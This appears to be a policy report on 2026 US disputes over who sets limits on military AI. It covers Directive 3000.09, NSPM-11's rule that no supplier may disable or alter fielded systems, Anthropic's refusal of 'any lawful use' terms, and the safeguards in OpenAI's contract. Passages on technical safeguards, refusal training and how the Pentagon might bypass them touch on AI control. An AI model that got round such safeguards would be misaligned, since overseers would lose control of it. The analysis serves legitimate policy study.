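# Industry views on government oversight of AI guardrails in national security

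## The rules on AI in national security and how they changed

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance imagery, search intercepted data, plan operations and steer weapons. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, reported 378 uses of AI across its components in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Private companies build the most capable models used for this work and sell them to both governments and ordinary customers. The agencies and the companies both have views on where the limits, usually called guardrails, should be, and in 2026 they fought over who gets to set them. A guardrail is any restriction on what people may do with an AI system or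 on what the system itself will do.

A guardrail can be set in four places, and who can enforce it depends on which one is used. Congress can write it into statute. Courts can then apply it if somebody has standing to sue, auditors and inspectors general can investigate breaches, and Congress can withhold money. Only another statute can repeal it. The president or a department head can instead write the limit into agency policy, such as a directive or a presidential memorandum. Superiors enforce a policy through the chain of command, and the official who issued it, or a successor, can waive or withdraw it without approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

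A contract binds the agency and the supplier, meaning the company that provides the model or service, whether directly or through another contractor. AI developers usually come to the negotiation with a usage policy, their written rules on what customers may do with their models. Either party can enforce the contract. The agency can terminate it, and the supplier can go to court or decline to renew, though a supplier that cannot see into a classified network may never learn of a breach. Technical safeguards are limits built into the model or the software around it, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests or a filter that blocks them. They operate every time the system runs, without an official to enforce them, until whoever controls the system removes them.

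A call for "tighter government guardrails" can therefore mean either tighter limits on what agencies may do with AI or tighter government control over the companies that supply it. A developer may want limits on agencies but dread more control over its own business. In 2026 the Trump administration loosened the limits on agencies and tightened control over suppliers. It withdrew the most detailed list of uses forbidden to national security agencies, and in the same memorandum told those agencies to make sure that no supplier could block or switch off a system they depend on. A few months earlier, Congress had added some reporting duties for the Pentagon.

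### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

The oldest of these rules, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time of its release that the 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that an operator picked. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers both kinds. Its central requirement is that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

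Much of the rest is procedure. The armed services must test a system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Its controls must be easy for operators to understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. If a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, it must go through both rounds of approval again.

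Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers the local defence of bases, crewed platforms and deployed drones against objects, but not against people. A typical example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review that every weapon must undergo.

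The directive does not ban any particular weapon. A drone that hunted people with no operator watching would face the Pentagon's most demanding review, but the directive would allow it if the officials approved it. The directive also does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation described the term as flexible and said that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and setting.

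Officials sometimes describe the policy more strictly than that. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official cited the directive to support the claim that an operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive regulates weapons that by definition need no further human action once activated. It requires human judgment at some point, which may be during design or at launch. Part of the problem is unclear terminology. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observed that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommended updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

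The directive's scope matters as much to AI developers as its standard. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon. A language model that reads intelligence reports and proposes targets for an officer to approve would seem to fall outside it. The models that the large AI developers sell to the Pentagon are general-purpose models of this kind.

### The Biden memorandum of 2024

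President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25, October 2024) covered military and intelligence work as a whole, not just weapons. It directed agencies to adopt powerful AI quickly while protecting "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety". It also made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main contact for developers willing to let the government test their models before and after release.

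The companion Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security set out the concrete limits in two lists. The first covered prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They also could not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if the system had been rigorously tested and was supervised by trained personnel.

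The second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue if they met certain requirements. These uses included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone to take military or police action against them, and classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist. The agency had to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, and train the people who would oversee it. Its chief AI officer could waive these requirements but had to give reasons in writing.

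These rules constrained the government and did not depend on a supplier's cooperation. But they were only agency policy, so nobody outside the executive branch could enforce the lists, and a later president could cancel them unilaterally. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on which NSM-25 rested, though the memorandum itself remained in effect until June 2026.

### What Congress added in December 2025

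Congress sets defence policy each year through a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 in December 2025, and two of its provisions relate to the dispute.

Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver of Directive 3000.09, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Pentagon must give its reasons, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver will last, and it may put details in a classified annex. The section does not give Congress a veto over waivers. And if the Pentagon rewrote the directive to drop the senior review, there would be no waiver to report. The NDAA for fiscal year 2024 partly closes that gap by requiring the defense secretary to tell the same committees about any change to the directive within 30 days.

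Section 1533 requires the defense secretary to form a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, including their performance, security and fit with the department's ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027. Under the section, the Pentagon chooses how to use the models, but suppliers will eventually have to produce whatever evidence the framework requires.

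### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the department that called for an "AI-first" force and challenged AI developers' usage policies. He ordered the Pentagon's acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. This language allows the government to use a model for any purpose the law permits and bars the supplier from adding its own limits.

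The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", which now covered what the Pentagon expected of suppliers as well as its own duties. Since 2021, the Pentagon had used the term for putting its ethical principles into practice, such as keeping humans responsible for AI and able to switch off a system that misbehaves. GAO read the January strategy as clarifying that Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

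There is a reasonable case for the order. A military that plans an operation around a tool needs to know that the tool will work, and a supplier's lawyers have no democratic mandate to decide which lawful missions go ahead. "Any lawful use" is also narrower than "any use", because the Constitution, federal statutes and the law of war still apply. But the word "lawful" leaves out limits that are only policy, such as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. If a supplier signs the clause without adding limits of its own, the only outside limits come from statutes, treaties and the courts, which barely address some of the most contested uses. This was one reason Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused the new terms.

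Meanwhile, the Pentagon had few staff to oversee responsible use of AI. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reported GAO's finding that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The office belongs to the chief digital and AI officer, who reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025 and has since reported a level lower, to an under secretary. GAO recommended that the officer address the staffing needs and define roles in the forum where the services settle such questions.

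### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that covers the framework and its two lists. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, justified the change by saying that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) summed up the new approach as closer collaboration with AI companies, so long as they comply with Pentagon demands.

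The policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Under "adaptation", they must draw on commercial and open-source technology from many suppliers, and may customise or build their own where commercial products do not meet their needs. "Assurance" requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to comply with law and government policy. Under "accountability", agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance.

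The assurance pillar contains the provision that worries suppliers most. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule applies to what a company could do, regardless of its record or promises, so a developer that hosts its model on its own servers and can cut off access has a forbidden capability even if it never uses it. It is unclear whether government approval would make that capability permissible. In the memorandum, the words about approval follow "materially modify" and may apply only to that, whereas the fact sheet applies them to disabling and degrading as well.

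The rule's effect on technical safeguards is also unclear. If a developer trained a model before delivery to refuse certain requests, and disclosed this, the refusal would change nothing after fielding, but it would still prevent a use. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards "a given set of objectives". This suggests that the government expects to do the shaping, but the text does not settle the point.

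Section 3(b) requires the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to direct the termination of contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontracts, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through a larger contractor. The government may terminate for convenience, where it ends the contract without alleging fault and pays for work done, or for default, where it holds that the supplier failed to perform and can charge the supplier for the cost of a replacement. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct or specify how many incidents would make one.

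Agencies may grant exceptions of up to one year when they need a company for national security reasons, such as an operational imperative or the sharing of threat intelligence. The agency head must report each exception within 30 days to the White House advisers for national security and for science and technology. The memorandum does not require exceptions to be reported to Congress, although waivers of the autonomous weapons directive must be. Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the four pillars will become contract requirements and advises suppliers to watch for them.

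The limits on government are weaker. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* pointed out that the White House neither defined terms such as unlawful surveillance nor explained how anyone would enforce the ban. The list of definitions in NSPM-11 covers reliability, robustness and chain of command, but not surveillance or censorship. Under a closing clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service". That is harsh, since the Constitution and privacy statutes still bind agencies whatever a memorandum contains, but a general instruction to obey the law did replace the specific prohibitions of 2024.

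### Which deadlines were met

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to later documents and gave officials 90 or 120 days to produce them. The termination rule has no deadline. The main tasks for the rules on AI use were these:

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update of Directive 3000.09 | Defense secretary |
| 3 September 2026 | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and Office of Management and Budget |
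| 3 September 2026 | Classified annex | No official named |
| 3 September 2026 | Roadmap for computing resources, with an AI test range | White House science adviser and Office of Management and Budget |
| 3 October 2026 | Faster procurement of models from several suppliers | Defense secretary, director of national intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence elements |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing and validating national security AI | Defense secretary, through the National Security Agency, and director of national intelligence |

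It is not publicly known whether officials met these dates. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports that the Pentagon has issued a new version of Directive 3000.09 or that it missed the deadline. The 2023 version is the latest one public. The Pentagon could have changed the directive on time without public notice, because it must report a change to the defence committees but need not announce it. However, it cleared the 2023 directive for public release, so withholding a new version would be a change from how it handled the last one.

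Expectations for the revision differ. Attorneys at Crowell & Moring thought it might radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the revision would include, and told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who handled the 2023 update, was less worried. He trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and noted that his team had drafted that version to adapt to new technology.

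On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will field such weapons and bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The milestones Vincent described do not include revising the directive.

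The policy for national security systems may matter more to AI developers, because any successor to Biden's 2024 lists would most likely appear there. NSPM-11 calls for the policy to be consistent, where appropriate, with the guidance for civilian agencies, which keeps a category of "high-impact" AI with minimum safeguards. National security agencies could therefore get back something like the second list, though the civilian guidance has no equivalent of the first.

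### What the law permits on the two disputed uses

The Pentagon and its suppliers have argued mainly over two uses of AI, and the phrase "any lawful use" permits a good deal in both cases.

The first is weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. No federal statute or treaty in force bans them as a class. The law of war still governs their use. An attack must distinguish combatants from civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military advantage. A weapon incapable of meeting those rules would be unlawful with or without AI. Beyond that, the constraint is Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy. The Pentagon could discipline a commander who fielded an autonomous weapon without the senior review, but skipping the review would not by itself break a statute. Congress has gone furthest on nuclear weapons. The NDAA for fiscal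 year 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise human control over a president's decision to use them. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would put firmer limits on both nuclear and conventional weapons into law.

The second use is the bulk analysis of commercially available data about Americans, which agencies buy. Phone apps, advertisers and data brokers collect and sell records of where people go, what they read online and what they buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over a week or more of a person's location history. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for location data it buys, and other agencies have taken a similar view. The Stored Communications Act restricts what phone and internet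 providers may give the government, but it largely does not cover brokers who got the data from other sources.

Some rules apply after an agency buys data. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. Intelligence units must follow procedures, approved by the attorney general, on what information about Americans they may collect and how long they may keep it. The Pentagon's version treats data that anyone can buy as publicly available. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules with collection in mind. The number of analysts used to limit how much data the government could analyse, but a model that can combine location, browsing and purchase records for millions of people removes that limit, even if the government collects nothing new.

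As far as the public record shows, no federal statute generally requires a warrant for such purchases or addresses what AI may then do with the data. The ban on "unlawful surveillance" in NSPM-11 therefore does little here, because an agency that bought the data lawfully and followed its own procedures could argue that the surveillance was lawful too. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

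## Developers that want to keep their own limits

Anthropic based its case for keeping its own limits on this gap in the law. By February 2026 the company had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its Claude models, but it was holding out for bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended both bans on 26 February, the day before a Pentagon deadline for giving them up. The two bans rest on different arguments, and a person could accept one and reject the other.

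### Mass domestic surveillance

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if such surveillance is now legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. He gave the example of data about Americans that agencies buy without a warrant, which a powerful model can assemble into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic took up the point in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March when it sued over the Pentagon's response. The complaint says that these techniques "would have been unimaginable" when Congress set the existing rules, and that AI can both make more mistakes than older methods and amplify their effects.

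An obvious objection is that updating the law is Congress's job, and until it does, the current law is the one elected representatives chose. Amodei pointed to bipartisan opposition in Congress to warrantless purchases, but it has not produced a statute. Anthropic's position is easier to defend as a claim about its own product, because its refusal does not change what the government may lawfully do. Agencies keep the data and can analyse it with other tools, and Anthropic only declines to supply the one that makes analysis on this scale easy.

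This exclusion looks permanent. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and a day later Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) called it a violation of fundamental rights. Better models would not weaken either reason. A new statute might make the exclusion redundant by banning the same thing. If Congress instead explicitly authorised such surveillance, the argument about outdated law would no longer apply, but the one about rights still would, so Anthropic would presumably still refuse.

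### Fully autonomous weapons

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. He did not object to such weapons on principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He described partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, as vital to defending democracy.

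The technical reason given in the complaint is that a language model samples its output from a probability distribution instead of following fixed rules, so the same prompt can produce two different answers, and the model can present a falsehood with confidence. Anthropic had also never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous use. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, supports the argument by contrasting these models with older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which defend ships and bases against missiles. Those systems follow fixed if-then rules, and when they have failed, with tragic results, engineers could trace the cause. Nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave in conditions unlike its training data, which a battlefield is likely to produce.

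As worded, this exclusion is temporary, but better models alone would not end it, because Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons also need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, and wrote that it had not accepted. Neither of Anthropic's February statements included a test or an error rate that would be good enough, so it is unclear who would decide when the exclusion should end. Developers have released much more capable models since February.

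The Pentagon could answer that Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing and senior review, which an unreliable model ought to fail. On that view, Anthropic should disclose what it knows about Claude's weaknesses and let the buyer decide. Amodei replied that the company would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". On this reasoning, a developer can refuse to sell a product for a use it wasn't designed for, even if the buyer accepts the risk, because other people would also be in danger. The argument is stronger in urgent cases, when the Pentagon can waive the senior review.

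It is less clear which weapons the exclusion covers. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. In the complaint, the company's lawyers described the forbidden use as lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". A drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can call it off counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but it has human oversight, so Anthropic's limit might permit it.

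### What Anthropic accepted and what oversight it wanted

Outside the two exclusions, Anthropic accepted a wide range of military work, some of it close to combat. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, in June 2024. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses, and according to the complaint, the cyber work could be offensive as well as defensive. Anthropic also built Claude Gov models for national security agencies. These refuse fewer requests than the civilian models, and a government addendum to the usage policy allows agencies to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the civilian policy forbids. In February, Anthropic told NBC News that the military could also use its models for missile defence.

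The company also promised an orderly handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to keep providing the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it.

Anthropic asked for little government oversight, even though its arguments depend heavily on the lack of it. Amodei wrote that the law lags behind the technology and that autonomous weapons need guardrails, but in his February statement he did not propose a bill, an inspector or a reporting duty, or ask for a right to audit how the Pentagon used Claude. His specific requests were to keep the two exclusions in the contract and to do joint research on reliability. He also implied that Congress should regulate bulk analysis of purchased data and that the Pentagon should show it can supervise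 autonomous weapons, with the contract excluding both uses until then.

### From the first talks to the refusal

The Pentagon had worked under both exclusions before it objected to them. In autumn 2025 it began negotiating with Anthropic to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and asked the company to drop its usage policy and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for the two exclusions. Later that year the Pentagon extended the demand to every current and future deployment of Claude. Hegseth's January strategy then made "any lawful use" the standard for all the department's AI contracts.

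In mid-February a Pentagon source told reporters that the department was close to cutting ties and would make sure Anthropic "pay a price". Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, and a senior official then set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the Pentagon threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain government work. It also threatened to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an outside summary of the case, gives much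 the same account of the talks.

On 26 February Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the request. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation shortly after the deadline, and the two sides have been in court over it since March.

### Support from employees of other laboratories

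Before the deadline, employees at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported close to 900 by 10 March. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same two limits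 on its Gemini models.

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, Dean and other employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief, which lets people outside a case advise the judge. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports 37 signers, who described themselves as engineers, researchers, scientists and other professionals. They signed in a personal capacity, and neither company joined the brief.

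Protect Democracy, the advocacy group whose lawyers filed the brief, reproduces its central passage in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026). The signers called the concerns behind Anthropic's limits "legitimate and widely recognized within our scientific community". In their view, even the best current systems are not safe or reliable enough to choose and kill targets on their own, and nobody should be able to use them for mass surveillance of Americans. They wrote that guardrails must exist but that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails", and they did not insist that suppliers set the limits. *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026) quotes their warning that punishing a leading American developer would hurt the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness.

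The brief is useful evidence on reliability, because its signers know the technology and most work for companies that stood to gain from Anthropic's removal. Those companies are not purely rivals, though, since Anthropic's court disclosure lists Google as an affiliate. The brief is weaker evidence of what the laboratories as a whole believe, because the signers were a small group who chose to come forward. On surveillance, the signers are experts on what the models can do with the data, but they have no special authority on the political question of whether the government should be allowed to do it.

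One large company, Microsoft, did take a position in its own name. In its amicus brief (2026), it opposed using AI for mass surveillance within the United States and opposed letting autonomous machines start a war on their own. The first limit matches Anthropic's, but the second is much looser because it would allow a drone to choose and kill a target in a war that people had started. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it builds Anthropic's models into products that it sells to the Pentagon.

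Some Google employees wanted to go further than Anthropic. In April more than 560 of them, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work altogether. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, they argued that harmful uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance could happen without employees' knowledge. Their argument challenges Anthropic's approach as well as Google's, because a contract that forbids two uses on a classified network depends largely on the customer's good faith.

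### Whether a company should decide

The administration mainly objected to a private company setting military policy. Hegseth wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", DW reported. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'* quoted Trump accusing Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Despite the insults, the objection is a serious one. Voters can remove a president who misuses weapons or surveillance, and Congress can cut off the money, but neither can remove Amodei. And if every supplier set its own exclusions, the armed forces would have to plan around a different set of private rules for each one.

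Amodei agreed that the military, not Anthropic, should make military decisions. He wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and that its exclusions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Such exclusions address the fear that a supplier might veto a mission halfway through, because the military knows the contract's limits before it plans the mission. Some officials evidently doubted the distinction. Fox News reported in February that the Pentagon's review of Anthropic was prompted by questions about the raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The distinction also doesn't fully answer the objection, since ruling out a whole category of use is a bigger policy choice than objecting to one raid.

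Anthropic's lawyers added in the complaint that the usage policy gives the company no special ability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" government operations. If so, the limits threaten the military less than officials suggested, but they also protect the public less.

Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Amodei called the choice of contractor "the Department's prerogative" and offered to help with the move. A company that declines a sale leaves the policy decision with the government. The strength of this reply depends on whether the Pentagon has other suppliers. In February Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and officials admitted that replacing it would be disruptive. But OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within a day or so of Anthropic's refusal, and in September the department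 said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. If every leading developer had held to the same two exclusions, as the signers of the open letter wanted, the Pentagon would have had no comparable supplier. The industry would then have been setting policy in practice, and the objection would be much harder to answer.

The exclusions had some support in Congress. In *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called them "commonsense policies" that most Americans support. But his support has no legal force, and he described the weapons limit as a ban on fully autonomous operations without an off switch that a human can use, which is looser than Amodei's definition.

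### Whether the limits are too narrow

Human rights groups objected that Anthropic's limits were too weak. Four organisations filed a brief in March arguing that Claude was already helping the Pentagon commit war crimes in Iran in ways that those limits allowed. In Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), legal fellow Maddy Batt said the proposed limits permit both mass civilian death and "mass surveillance of non-citizens in the U.S." According to Tech Justice Law, the groups returned to court in June to argue that a ban on full autonomy "does not go far enough" to satisfy existing law. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports that a wider coalition called on technology companies to halt AI systems that support targeting decisions, even where a person makes the final choice.

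The critics are largely right about what the limits cover. Amodei's heading was "mass domestic surveillance", which could protect anyone in the country, but his text is about Americans. The complaint refers at one point to "U.S. persons", a term that in intelligence law includes permanent residents but generally leaves out people on temporary visas and those without legal status. None of these documents explains how many people surveillance must reach before it counts as "mass". The weapons exclusion does not cover a model that ranks hundreds of targets for an officer to approve in a few seconds each.

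Whether Claude helped anyone commit war crimes depends on what the model did in particular strikes and whether those strikes broke the law of war. That law applies whatever the contract permits, so the limits cannot settle the question.

Anthropic called its exclusions narrow and has never presented them as a complete code for the use of AI in war. It argued in their favour that, to its knowledge, they had not affected a single government mission. Amodei also read them narrowly in a June interview with Bloomberg, saying he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Broader limits would address more of the human rights groups' concerns, but they would also involve Anthropic more in the targeting decisions that it says belong to the military.

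## Developers that accept lawful use with negotiated safeguards

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said it shared Anthropic's two red lines, but it accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes", with negotiated safeguards. By 1 May, seven other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had also reached agreements for lawful use.

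OpenAI had already debated the clause for a less sensitive deployment. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company spent months considering whether its employees would accept "all lawful uses" before it agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which announced the deal on 9 February, argued that the people who defend the country should have the best tools available.

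### The case for accepting lawful use

A developer that accepts the government's authority over lawful uses doesn't have to justify a private company's veto over elected officials' decisions. It can still decide how to build its product, where to run it and which requests to refuse, and it can negotiate these terms before signing a contract.

Supporters can also argue that technical safeguards protect the public better than a list of forbidden uses, because a filter checks every request while a written ban depends on the customer obeying it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. The claim has some basis, since Anthropic's models for national security agencies refuse fewer requests than its civilian ones.

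If a developer turns down a contract, the Pentagon will buy from another supplier, which may ask for fewer safeguards. The looser terms that Google and Nvidia reportedly accepted in the spring are consistent with this argument, but also with the opposite one, that each company's acceptance makes it harder for the next to refuse. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, noted that Google could defend its deal by pointing out that other companies had also agreed.

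OpenAI tried to reduce that pressure by asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI laboratories. It also asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic and opposed designating the company a supply-chain risk. In early March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still pressing for Anthropic to get the same terms, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI* reported that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that Anthropic had already rejected this compromise. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the deal.

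### OpenAI's agreement, term by term

OpenAI published several paragraphs of the contract and described other terms in its own words. It said it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, and named no other remedy. The terms still differ in practical effect, because some are promises by the Pentagon and others are controls that OpenAI says it operates itself.

| Term | What OpenAI published | If the government breaches it |
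|---|---|---|
| Use for all lawful purposes | Contract text | OpenAI can terminate; courts or inspectors general may also act against an illegal use |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | Contract text | OpenAI can terminate |
| Realistic testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems | Contract text | OpenAI can terminate |
| No taking over of high-stakes decisions that require human approval | Contract text | OpenAI can terminate |
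| Compliance with privacy, intelligence and policing law | Contract text | OpenAI can terminate; the usual legal remedies also apply |
| No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Text of the March amendment | OpenAI can terminate, even if the surveillance is legal |
| No use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies | OpenAI's description | Unclear, because the assurance may not be in the contract |
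| Models run only in the cloud | OpenAI's description | The Pentagon would first need a copy of the model; OpenAI can terminate |
| OpenAI controls the technical safeguards | OpenAI's description | The safeguards should block a forbidden request; OpenAI can terminate if the Pentagon bypasses them |
| Cleared OpenAI staff take part | OpenAI's description | Staff could warn the company; OpenAI can terminate if the Pentagon shuts them out |

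The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's public red line. The company lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" without conditions, but the contract forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which may not mean the same thing. The Pentagon could argue that the ban does not apply to an autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved under the directive. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, since it covers only decisions for which existing rules require a human's approval.

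The testing requirement is firmer. It cites the directive by date (25 January 2023) and restates the duty to test AI in realistic environments before deployment.

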